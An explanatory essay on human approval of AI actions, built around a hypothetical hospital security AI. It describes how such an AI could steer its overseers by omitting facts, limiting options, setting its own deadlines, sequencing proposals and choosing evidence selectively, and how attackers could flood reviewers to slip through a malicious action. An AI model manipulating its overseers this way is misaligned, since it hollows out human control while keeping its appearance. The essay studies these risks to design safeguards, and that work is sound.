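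People can also respond to too many prompts by turning them off, which the model doesn't account for. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. Asking people to approve every trivial step may therefore lead them to turn off all the prompts.

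An intruder can flood the hospital's overseers with false alarms until they are tired enough to approve a malicious request, even if the queue stays short. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When the guard sent only 26 per cent, the attack didn't begin to work until the attacker had added about 100. With 250, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, which was also the highest rate it reached against the stricter guard. These figures assume that the guard always sends the malicious action to the reviewer, which is less certain when it sends fewer actions.

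Pooling gives the hospital some protection against this. Fifty extra requests shared among ten overseers add only five to each person's load, so the attacker would need to send about 500 to give each of them 50. At night, with two overseers on duty, 100 would be enough.

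## What makes an approval the human's own decision

An overseer can read every request carefully and still have little influence on the outcome, because the AI chose what went into the brief. A decision is independent if it would change with the facts of the case, even if the brief stayed the same. The hospital can test for this by changing the facts but not the brief, and can also do the reverse.

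### The facts test and the brief test

The facts test checks whether an overseer's decision changes when the facts change but the brief doesn't. The hospital's first 40-word brief, for example, recommends disconnecting servers A, B and C and leaves out the contractor's maintenance booking. Suppose the booking exists on Monday night but not on Tuesday night, and nothing else differs. An overseer who opens the maintenance calendar may disconnect only C on Monday and all three on Tuesday, but one who relies on the brief has no basis for treating the two nights differently.

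The brief test varies the brief while the facts of the case stay the same. The hospital could give one group of overseers the first 40-word brief and a similar group the improved one, which mentions the booking and asks whether to disconnect all three servers or only C. If most of the first group disconnect all three and most of the second disconnect only C, the decision depends on how the brief is written.

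An independent overseer passes both tests. An overseer who refuses every request passes the brief test, because the brief's wording doesn't affect their decision, but fails the facts test, because the facts don't affect it either. An overseer who checks whether the suspicious login happened, but otherwise accepts the recommendation, passes the facts test on that point and can still fail the brief test on everything else.

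The test counts only changes that should alter the answer, and its result is a matter of degree. If the hospital ran 100 pairs of cases that differed in one decisive fact, its overseers might change their answer in 60. Microsoft's phishing trial came close to a test of decision briefs. Analysts who saw the agent's mistaken all-clear missed far more threats than those who saw no verdict, although the order of the emails also differed.

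An overseer can fail the test without being careless. If the contractor's booking is in a system that overseers can't open, even a diligent overseer depends on the AI to mention it.

### Attention, agreement and the right to refuse

Suppose an overseer spends five minutes on the first 40-word brief, weighs every sentence and approves. They paid full attention, but they would have approved whether or not the booking existed.

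An overseer can agree with an AI every time and still be deciding independently, but neither perfect agreement nor perfect accuracy proves it. If an AI is right about all 10,000 of its requests, two overseers who approve every one will have identical records, even if the first confirms from the logs each time that the AI is right and the second presses "approve" without looking. The records match because no request gave either overseer a reason to refuse. A single planted request, with a convincing brief but facts that don't justify approval, would show the difference, because the first overseer would check the logs and refuse it while the second would approve it.

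A legal right to refuse isn't enough either. Suppose an overseer knows about the booking, but the request offers only two choices: disconnect all three servers, or leave all three connected with an intruder on C. The overseer approves on both nights, because leaving the intruder on the network is worse than a night of paper drug orders, and so fails the facts test despite knowing the facts. If staff could have disconnected C alone, including that option in the brief would have changed the answer, so by omitting it the AI decided what happened to A and B. If the network allowed only those two choices, circumstances rather than the AI forced the approval.

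### The argument that the AI decides

Someone who finds these cases worrying might argue that heavy framing moves the whole decision to the AI:

1. The AI selects the cases, facts and options that reach the overseer.
2. The overseer has no time to check the selection.
3. Whoever controls the cases, facts and options largely controls the outcome.
4. The AI therefore largely makes the decision, and the human signs it.

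How much control the AI has over what overseers see depends on who designed the approval gate. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers build current agents to determine how their own work is presented, and that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can inspect the process independently. The hospital can reduce the AI's control by having separate software determine which actions need approval, using a fixed template that requires alternatives and a default, and letting overseers keep the logs and the maintenance calendar open on a second screen. Overseers also know things that no AI told them, such as that the contractor was in the building at six. None of this helps with requests that a filter settles alone, because no overseer sees them.

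Whether the hospital has time to check depends on the attack. With a staffed desk, it has about 22 minutes to spare before the average breakout in 2025, and opening a calendar takes well under a minute. The fastest intruders leave no time to check anything. For attacks in between, time is often short because of the hospital's own staffing and targets, which it can change.

An overseer can save time by checking only a sample of a brief's claims. If one claim is false, opening the sources of a randomly chosen tenth of the claims gives the overseer a 10 per cent chance of catching it. Over 20 such briefs, the chance of catching at least one false claim is 88 per cent. Sampling would therefore help the hospital learn that its AI is unreliable, but it would do little for tonight's decision.

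Economists and political scientists have studied for decades, mostly with legislatures and firms in mind, whether someone who controls the cases, facts and options also controls the outcome.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, an agent proposes a project to a principal, who has formal authority and can always overrule the agent. At least one of the possible projects would be very bad for the principal, who can't tell which without investigating.

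The principal becomes informed with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks the project they like best, worth $B$. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, which is worth $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal can expect

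$$E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B.$$

Suppose the hospital's overseer investigates 20 per cent of cases, the AI understands 90 per cent of all cases, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. Rubber-stamping the requests they haven't investigated gives the overseer a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.776 of $B$, whereas refusing them all would give only 0.2. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for this overseer, but it gives the AI real authority in 72 per cent of cases.

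Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift real authority to the agent. In a version of their model with a deadline, a principal with less time spends less time investigating, and one who trusts the agent enough approves without checking. They also note that an agent whose interests differ from the principal's might delay a proposal to avoid scrutiny, so a late proposal could be a warning sign. They don't model this formally, but the hospital could act on it with little effort by recording when the AI first had the evidence for its request, because a request that arrives two minutes before its deadline on hour-old evidence deserves closer scrutiny.

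Their model also covers a principal, here the overseer, who has no time to investigate. If the agent can supply "hard" information, which the principal can verify instantly, the principal can refuse any proposal that doesn't include proof ruling out the worst outcome. The hospital could refuse requests to disconnect the pharmacy's server unless they include a live link to the maintenance calendar. The AI would still write the brief, but it couldn't get approval without showing the maintenance schedule.

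Counting refusals is a poor way to find out who has real authority. As Aghion and Tirole note, agents who expect a refusal don't make the proposal. An AI that has learned what the overseers won't accept may stop asking for it, so even a 100 per cent approval rate could reflect firm human control.

In a firm, a boss who seldom overrules subordinates loses some control, but the subordinates put more effort into their proposals. An AI probably doesn't need that encouragement, so the hospital would lose control without getting the same benefit.

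### Proposals to take or leave

An overseer with no workable alternative is much like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, only one official, such as a school superintendent, can propose a budget, and that official wants the largest one possible. Voters can accept the proposal or fall back on a spending level set by law. The worse the fallback is for them, the larger the budget the official can get through.

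Suppose a hospital overseer thinks the right response to an intrusion is to disconnect four of twelve servers, and that each extra server disconnected is exactly as bad as each one missed. The AI's training favours disconnecting as many as possible.

| What happens if the overseer refuses | Largest request the overseer will approve |
|---|---|
| No servers disconnected | 8 servers |
| 2 servers disconnected | 6 servers |
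| 3 servers disconnected | 5 servers |
| 4 servers disconnected | 4 servers |

This overseer has all the facts, reads carefully and is free to refuse, but may still approve twice as many disconnections as they think right. A bad default and the AI's sole right to make proposals are enough to cause this.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the official may impose some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. The tax improves the fallback, which weakens the official's threat. Likewise, the overseer may gain control if the hospital lets the AI disconnect a few clearly compromised servers without approval. In the example, authorising three in advance reduces the final number disconnected from eight to five.

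The AI's advantage also disappears if overseers can edit a request, as LangChain's gates allow, and write "four" themselves. They have to know that disconnecting four is possible and work out which four, so editing most helps overseers who have practised the standard responses.

Several overseers who decide by majority vote can do worse than a single overseer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who can make a new proposal after each vote. Its opening example also applies to three overseers who choose by majority between no action and plans W, X and Y.

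| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | No action | W | X | Y |
| Overseer 2 | X | Y | No action | W |
| Overseer 3 | Y | No action | W | X |

The AI favours W and has three rounds of proposals. It first proposes Y, which overseers 2 and 3 prefer to no action. It then proposes X, which overseers 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which overseers 1 and 3 prefer to X. Plan W goes ahead, although all three overseers would rather have done nothing. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this, because if they rejected Y in the first round, the AI could still steer them to X in the remaining two, and a majority prefers W to X.

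Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter gets their favourite outcome if every other outcome has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. A single overseer can keep refusing, so they never end up with something they like less than the default. A group in which anyone can veto has the same protection. Limiting the AI to one proposal would also help, because the example would then end with Y, which two of the three overseers prefer to no action. The danger is probably small in a hospital where everyone follows the same policy, but it could be serious if the overseers answer to departments with conflicting priorities.

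Deadlines also matter. Ali and colleagues compare their result with models of negotiation without a deadline and conclude that a strategic agenda setter "benefits from inventing excuses to establish one". In the hospital's brief, the 02:30 deadline came from the AI's own estimate of the intruder's speed, so an overseer has reason to ask what that estimate is based on.

### Persuasion without a false statement

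Even when an overseer has good options, an AI can sway their decision by choosing what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how far a sender can sway a perfectly rational receiver without lying. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions chooses which witnesses and forensic tests to use, but must report all the results honestly to a judge.

In the hospital example, suppose the AI considers disconnecting a server in 100 cases, and the action is justified in 30 of them. The overseer knows this rate and approves whenever the action is at least 50 per cent likely to be justified. The overseer would refuse all 100 with no brief, and would approve only the 30 justified cases with a brief that reveals everything. But the AI can get 60 approvals with the following pattern.

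| | Brief supports the action | Brief shows it is unjustified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action justified | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Action not justified | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

To produce this pattern truthfully, the AI needs a check that is positive in all 30 real intrusions and in 30 of the 70 harmless cases. It might check whether the login came from an unfamiliar address. The AI reports the result accurately each time but never phones the contractor, whose answer would distinguish real intrusions from harmless cases. When the overseer reads that the address is unfamiliar, the chance that the action is justified is 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent, so the overseer approves.

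Half of those approvals are wrong. The overseer is right in 70 cases out of 100, which is no better than refusing everything unread. The AI has used the information to get approvals without making the overseer's decisions any more accurate. Even if the overseer knows exactly how the AI chose its check, approving is no worse than refusing.

The most approvals the AI can win is the share of justified cases divided by the confidence the overseer requires. With $p$ for the share and $t$ for the required confidence,

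$$\text{maximum approval rate} = \frac{p}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 60\%,$$

provided $p$ is below $t$. If the overseer demanded 75 per cent confidence, the maximum would be 40 per cent, and at 90 per cent confidence it would be about 33. Stricter overseers are therefore harder to exploit, although they also refuse more justified actions when the evidence is honestly mixed.

An independent check works better. Suppose the overseer phones the contractor before every approval, and the call identifies four in five harmless cases and never clears a real intruder. At most 14 of the 70 unjustified actions could then go ahead, whatever the AI writes in its briefs, compared with 30 before.

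The model assumes that the AI settles on a way of investigating, that the overseer knows what it is, and that the AI can't hide a result. An AI that could hide results might do more damage. An AI with no tendency to seek approval wouldn't behave this way, and the model is not evidence of how common that tendency is. The behavior doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training that counts approvals as successes could produce it by itself.

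An AI that frames a decision has a great deal of influence over it, but how much depends on the default, the number of rounds and what the overseer can verify. The argument that the AI is the one deciding is strongest when the overseer must respond to a fast attack with only one brief, and the default outcome is terrible. It is much weaker when the overseer has ten minutes and a phone to check the AI's claims.

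### Presidents and their staff

Presidents, judges and executives have always made decisions from briefs their staff wrote, and people still call the decisions theirs. This precedent shows that institutions can work this way, but not that the person who signed made each decision. Aghion and Tirole observe that a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions, and that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

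Leaders also tend to have rival advisers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy's advisers argued for days over whether to bomb the Soviet missile sites or blockade the island. He therefore heard the weaknesses of each plan from the people who opposed it. A trial judge hears both sides too, but someone approving an AI's request is more like a Utah judge who approves a search warrant after reading only the police officer's account. A hospital could have a second AI, from a different developer, write the case against each request, though the approver would have more to read.

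Accountability also differs. An aide who misleads a president may lose their job, and an officer who lies in an affidavit commits a crime. The hospital can replace its AI or sue the company that makes it, but only after someone discovers the problem, perhaps months later. It also seems unfair to put all the blame on the overseer. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should follow real authority, so that directors who oversee fewer activities bear more responsibility for each. On that view, some of the blame would shift from an overseer with 90 seconds per request to the managers who set the pace.

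The most serious difference is that an AI's mistakes repeat. Suppose 100 hospitals each employ an analyst who has an independent 5 per cent chance of falling for a certain trick. An intruder who tries it at every hospital fools about five analysts. If all 100 hospitals use the same AI, with the same 5 per cent chance, the average is still five, but the intruder fools either all of them or none. An intruder with access to the same AI can also rehearse until a trick works. Overseers who share one brief have the same problem to a lesser degree.

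### Deferring to a better judge

Another reply is that the overseer does depend on the AI, but that this is not a fault. People defer to surgeons and pilots, and an overseer may do best by deferring to an AI with a better record than their own.

Suppose the AI is right about 99 per cent of requests and the overseer, working alone, about 90 per cent, with independent mistakes. In 1,000 requests they disagree 108 times, and the AI is right in 99 of those disagreements. An overseer who always defers to the AI makes 10 mistakes, instead of the 100 they would make by always following their own judgement.

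But an overseer who always defers adds only delay. If the overseer has no information that the AI lacks, approval must serve some purpose besides accuracy to justify the wait. Otherwise, the hospital should remove the approval gate, perhaps keeping a veto or an audit.

One purpose of human approval is to catch the AI's rare mistakes, and an overseer can do that without being the better judge overall. If checking the maintenance calendar exposed five of the AI's ten mistakes, and the overseer deferred to the AI in every other case, only five mistakes would remain, fewer than either could achieve alone. An AI's good record is also weak evidence about situations it doesn't include, such as an intruder who has learned to fool this particular AI, or a flaw in the AI's values that ordinary requests never expose.

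Approval can also settle questions that the AI has no claim to judge better than a human. One such question is how much risk to tonight's patients is worth taking to protect the whole network. This is partly a question of values, and the hospital may want a person responsible for those patients to answer it. The overseer then needs a brief that presents the trade-off, because a recommendation that already settles it would answer the question for them.

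A hospital can also make an independent decision in advance. If managers study the AI's record on disabling accounts and decide to trust it with that action, later approvals may be routine without meaning that the AI has taken over the decision. The facts test then applies to the policy, which passes if the managers would withdraw their trust when the record got worse. They could do so only if they kept measuring the record themselves.

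### What EU law requires

European data protection law separates human decisions from automated ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right could cover a refused loan or insurance claim, but it would rarely apply to disconnecting a server.

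An organisation can't avoid the article just by having a person sign off on automated decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that routinely applying automatically generated profiles, without any real influence on the result, doesn't count as human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful and carried out by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A European insurer that denied claims the way Cigna's doctors reportedly did would struggle to meet that standard.

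The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. SCHUFA produced only the score, and a bank decided on the loan. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's description that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their concern that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never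 invokes it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and SCHUFA had much of the real authority. The ruling also resembles the brief test, since a different score for the same applicant would usually have changed the bank's answer. The German court's finding that the bank relied on the score supports this. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove it alone, because a bank that investigated every applicant might agree with a very accurate score just as often.

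The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. These are mostly conditions for an independent decision. The article sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require anyone to show that overseers' answers depend on the facts.

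The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the uses where a wrong match could do the most harm. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The rule does not require them to use different evidence, so two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested match could satisfy it and make the same mistake.

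None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The hospital's AI would probably not count as high-risk even then, because under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components.

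Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a "refuse" button exists and that staff have had training on automation bias, but it takes an experiment like the facts test to find out whether anyone would press the button when the facts called for it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management.

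## Experiments on AI advice, and safeguards with their cost in time

Researchers have measured how much correct and incorrect AI advice changes people's decisions. Part of the change comes from anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first pulls a person's own estimate towards it. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 per cent when it had stopped at 65. A related effect, automation bias, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning, even when the available evidence suggests otherwise.

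### How AI advice moves doctors

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a countdown gave them ten seconds for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

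In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. With the countdown running, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, so these experts gave the AI a lot of weight. Doing so can help, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

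But averaging can also change a yes-or-no decision. One type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. An expert who would have estimated 20 per cent alone, but averages that with the AI's estimate of 40, arrives at 30 and passes the sample. In 67 of the 560 judgements with AI help, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38, or 7 per cent of all 560. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but the switches did slightly more harm than good.

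The 7 per cent is only a rough guide to the risk from wrong advice. It may understate the risk because it is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. It may also overstate it, because some experts would have changed sides anyway and no group repeated the task without the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common (there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without), but it made the resulting errors larger, with an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

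Doctors in other specialties respond in much the same way. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patient cases. An AI's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, and adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanation did not predict whether it changed what they prescribed. *Do as AI say* reports that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from another person. Labelling a brief as AI-written is therefore unlikely to do much to protect an overseer from inaccurate advice.

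### Placement, reasons and personal appeals

The position of an AI summary affects how much it influences people. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. The researchers made some summaries and sets of reviews positive and others negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

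On a five-point scale, the summary moved participants' opinions in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either order. Participants also underestimated the summary's influence, which was larger than that of the reviews in about 28 per cent of cases. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16 per cent.

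An overseer at an approval gate usually reads the brief first and the logs later, if at all. That order gives the brief the most influence. Encouragingly, people who went on to read the original reviews changed their minds. But four reviews take a minute or two to read, while an overseer can't read a night's worth of server logs.

Reasons can make an AI's answer more persuasive even on moral questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, four of them before the participant spoke. Others heard an answer from a recorded voice they believed was an AI, with or without a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people consider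 right.

People conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't, by a large margin of 0.80 standard deviations. The researchers detected no difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority, but with about 40 people in each group they could easily have missed one. The paper is also unclear about which answers it scored conformity against, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

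In the group with human actors, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the ones participants wrote down privately, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group with the reasoning AI. Many people apparently agreed aloud with the actors just to avoid standing out, whereas those who agreed with the AI mostly did so in private too. A brief that gives a reason for its recommendation may therefore change the overseer's own view of how much risk to tonight's patients is acceptable, which is fine if the reason is good.

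An AI can also tailor its arguments to the reader. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparable shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI tied its arguments to the person's job, income, age and values, the proportion who changed their ranking rose from 35 to 59 per cent. People given these tailored arguments felt more influenced but didn't rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy or more correct. A hospital can reduce this risk without slowing approval by keeping information about individual overseers, including their past decisions, from the AI that writes the briefs.

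### What applies to a 90-second decision

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment whose pace was closest to an overseer's. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. Some had an on-screen timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. The AI suggested the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time.

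In the second of the two experiments, with 316 people, time pressure made participants rely more on bad advice. Those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately followed 41 per cent of its wrong or inferior suggestions without time pressure and 59 per cent with it. The advice still helped people who were under time pressure. Those without AI scored 51 per cent, while those who saw its suggestions immediately scored 74 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 70.

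An overseer with 90 seconds should therefore expect to benefit from a good AI but also to follow some of its mistakes, and more of them when rushed. Experience helps only a little. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists still relied on the AI, though somewhat less.

The percentages don't carry over to overseers. The pathologists could see the whole image, and the alien puzzles showed every fact the participants needed, but an overseer's brief may leave out the decisive fact, which makes a mistake harder to catch. The AIs in these experiments were also wrong often enough to make people wary, while an overseer whose AI has been right for months has less reason to check. Overseers do have some advantages, since the hospital can train them and give them better sources, and they know that patients depend on the answer.

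### Seven safeguards and their cost

The hospital could add several safeguards to its approval gate. The table gives the estimated extra delay for a single request at the staffed desk, where approval currently takes 95 seconds.

| Safeguard | Extra delay |
|---|---|
| A quick judgement before the recommendation appears | 15 seconds |
| A record from a source the AI doesn't control | 6 seconds if it is already on screen |
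| A second AI that argues for refusal | 20 seconds |
| A second approver with a different brief | 35 seconds |
| Options in random order | Almost none |
| Planted test cases | Almost none |
| A button that buys more time | None, or about 3 minutes when someone uses it |

### A judgement before the recommendation

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty thinking. Designers of AI tools borrowed the idea under the name cognitive forcing. One version asks people for their own answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't anchor theirs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants who used these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's advice with an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

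*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the forcing designs behind this improvement also made people follow less of the AI's correct advice. Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest the same trade-off. Under time pressure, participants who answered first followed 44 per cent of the bad suggestions instead of 59, but their overall accuracy was about the same, at 76 per cent compared with 74. They also took 55 seconds per patient instead of 41. The difference was 17 seconds in the first experiment, so 15 seconds is a reasonable assumption for the hospital.

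The safeguard can still be useful at an approval gate even if overall accuracy is equal, because one kind of mistake may do much more harm than the other. If wrongly disconnecting the pharmacy's server is much worse than asking the AI to try again, the hospital should accept a few more refusals of sound requests in exchange for catching more harmful ones.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would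 happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

No prompt produced a statistically significant reduction in accepted faulty plans compared with having no prompt, although the abstract reports that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". People with that prompt did accept fewer faulty plans than those who considered a changed step. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, so an overseer's opinion of a safeguard isn't good evidence that it works. All the prompts came after people had seen the AI's plan and draft, which may be too late to prevent anchoring.

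Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also doesn't seem to help people notice that the AI is getting worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which 48 physicians worked with an AI whose reliability declined over time. Half made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Afterwards, only six physicians reported noticing the decline without being prompted, three from each half.

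Committing to an answer can also create bias. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) report in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it agreed with their own judgement. An overseer who makes a hasty, wrong first choice may therefore feel surer if the AI makes the same mistake, and may resist the AI's advice if it is correct.

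The evidence favours using a first judgement for some hospital requests, but not relying on it alone. The overseer would need to see the evidence and the possible actions without a recommendation. If the first screen left out the maintenance booking, an overseer could avoid anchoring and still make the wrong decision.

A warning about the AI's error rate takes less time. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting, in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Stressing the risk of error helped more than stressing accuracy. A brief could therefore use "wrong in 15 of 100 similar cases" instead of "85 per cent accurate", which adds about a second of reading.

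### Evidence from another source

The maintenance booking would be much harder to omit if software separate from the AI looked it up. Whenever a request named a server, that software could copy the relevant calendar entry onto the overseer's screen:

> Maintenance calendar, read directly: contractor booked on A and B tonight, 01:00 to 04:00. Entry made nine days ago by the facilities office.

This takes about six seconds to read. It also shows that the booking is nine days old, so tonight's intruder probably didn't create it. Opening the calendar themselves might take overseers 30 seconds, and many wouldn't bother. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Wang and colleagues' results also support showing people the source, since reading the original reviews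 could overturn an opinion formed from the AI summary.

Someone has to decide in advance which records to show. The hospital could include the maintenance calendar, the list of wards that depend on each server, and the account's recent logins. In an unusual case, these records would probably omit a decisive fact, such as an email about an emergency repair. A phone call might reveal it but would take minutes.

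### An AI that argues for refusal

A second AI, from a different developer, could write the strongest honest case against each request. In the hospital's example, it might write these 60 words:

> Disconnect only C and disable the account. Servers A and B show nothing unusual except logins, and a contractor had booked maintenance on both tonight. Cutting them off would force every ward to phone for lab results and write drug orders by hand. If the logins are from that maintenance, the disruption would achieve nothing. Phone the contractor before disconnecting A or B.

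Reading this takes about 15 of the assumed 20 seconds, which leaves five seconds to weigh it. The AI can write it while the overseer reads the main brief, so writing it adds no delay.

The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. Tsegai and colleagues' alert system, which included an AI that argued against another AI's conclusion, missed few attacks, but a third AI made the decision. Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of people felt they had enough information to decide when the summary and the reviews conflicted, compared with 89 per cent when the two agreed. That doubt is useful to an overseer if it leads to a phone call, but less useful if there is no time to make one.

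The hospital should be careful where it places the opposing brief. A summary had less influence when people had already read something else, so an objection at the bottom of the screen might have little effect. Showing the two briefs side by side, or alternating which comes first, would be fairer. The second AI should also read the logs itself, or it may repeat the first AI's mistake.

An AI that objects to everything may also teach overseers to skip its objections, since most will be weak if 99 requests in 100 are sound. It could instead say "no serious objection" when it has none, which would save time but would also let it filter what the overseer sees. A hospital could test the arrangement in a simulation before relying on it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a simulation of this kind, in which someone playing a bedside nurse followed a script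 to challenge doctors' decisions about unsafe AI advice.

### Different briefs and random order

Two approvers are less likely to make the same mistake if they read different briefs. One could read the requesting AI's recommendation, while the other reads evidence that separate software has gathered, with no recommendation. If each brief independently misleads its reader in 5 per cent of cases, both approvers are misled in one case in 400, compared with one in 20 when they share a brief. This estimate is optimistic, because an intruder's false evidence could appear in both briefs.

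If both must approve, the hospital has to wait for the slower one. With the review times used earlier, the wait averages 125 seconds, 35 more than for a single review. It also uses twice as much staff time. If each approver independently refuses one sound request in ten, the pair will refuse 19 per cent of sound requests.

Listing the options in random order takes almost no time. If the AI always lists its preferred action first, overseers may choose it more often because of its position alone. Shuffling the list doesn't stop an overseer from favouring the top option, but it prevents the AI from choosing which option benefits. It also lets the hospital measure the effect. If, in similar cases, overseers choose "disconnect all three" 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes last, position is influencing their decisions. The buttons should stay in fixed places,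 because a person in a hurry may press where "refuse" was a minute ago.

### Planted cases and a button for more time

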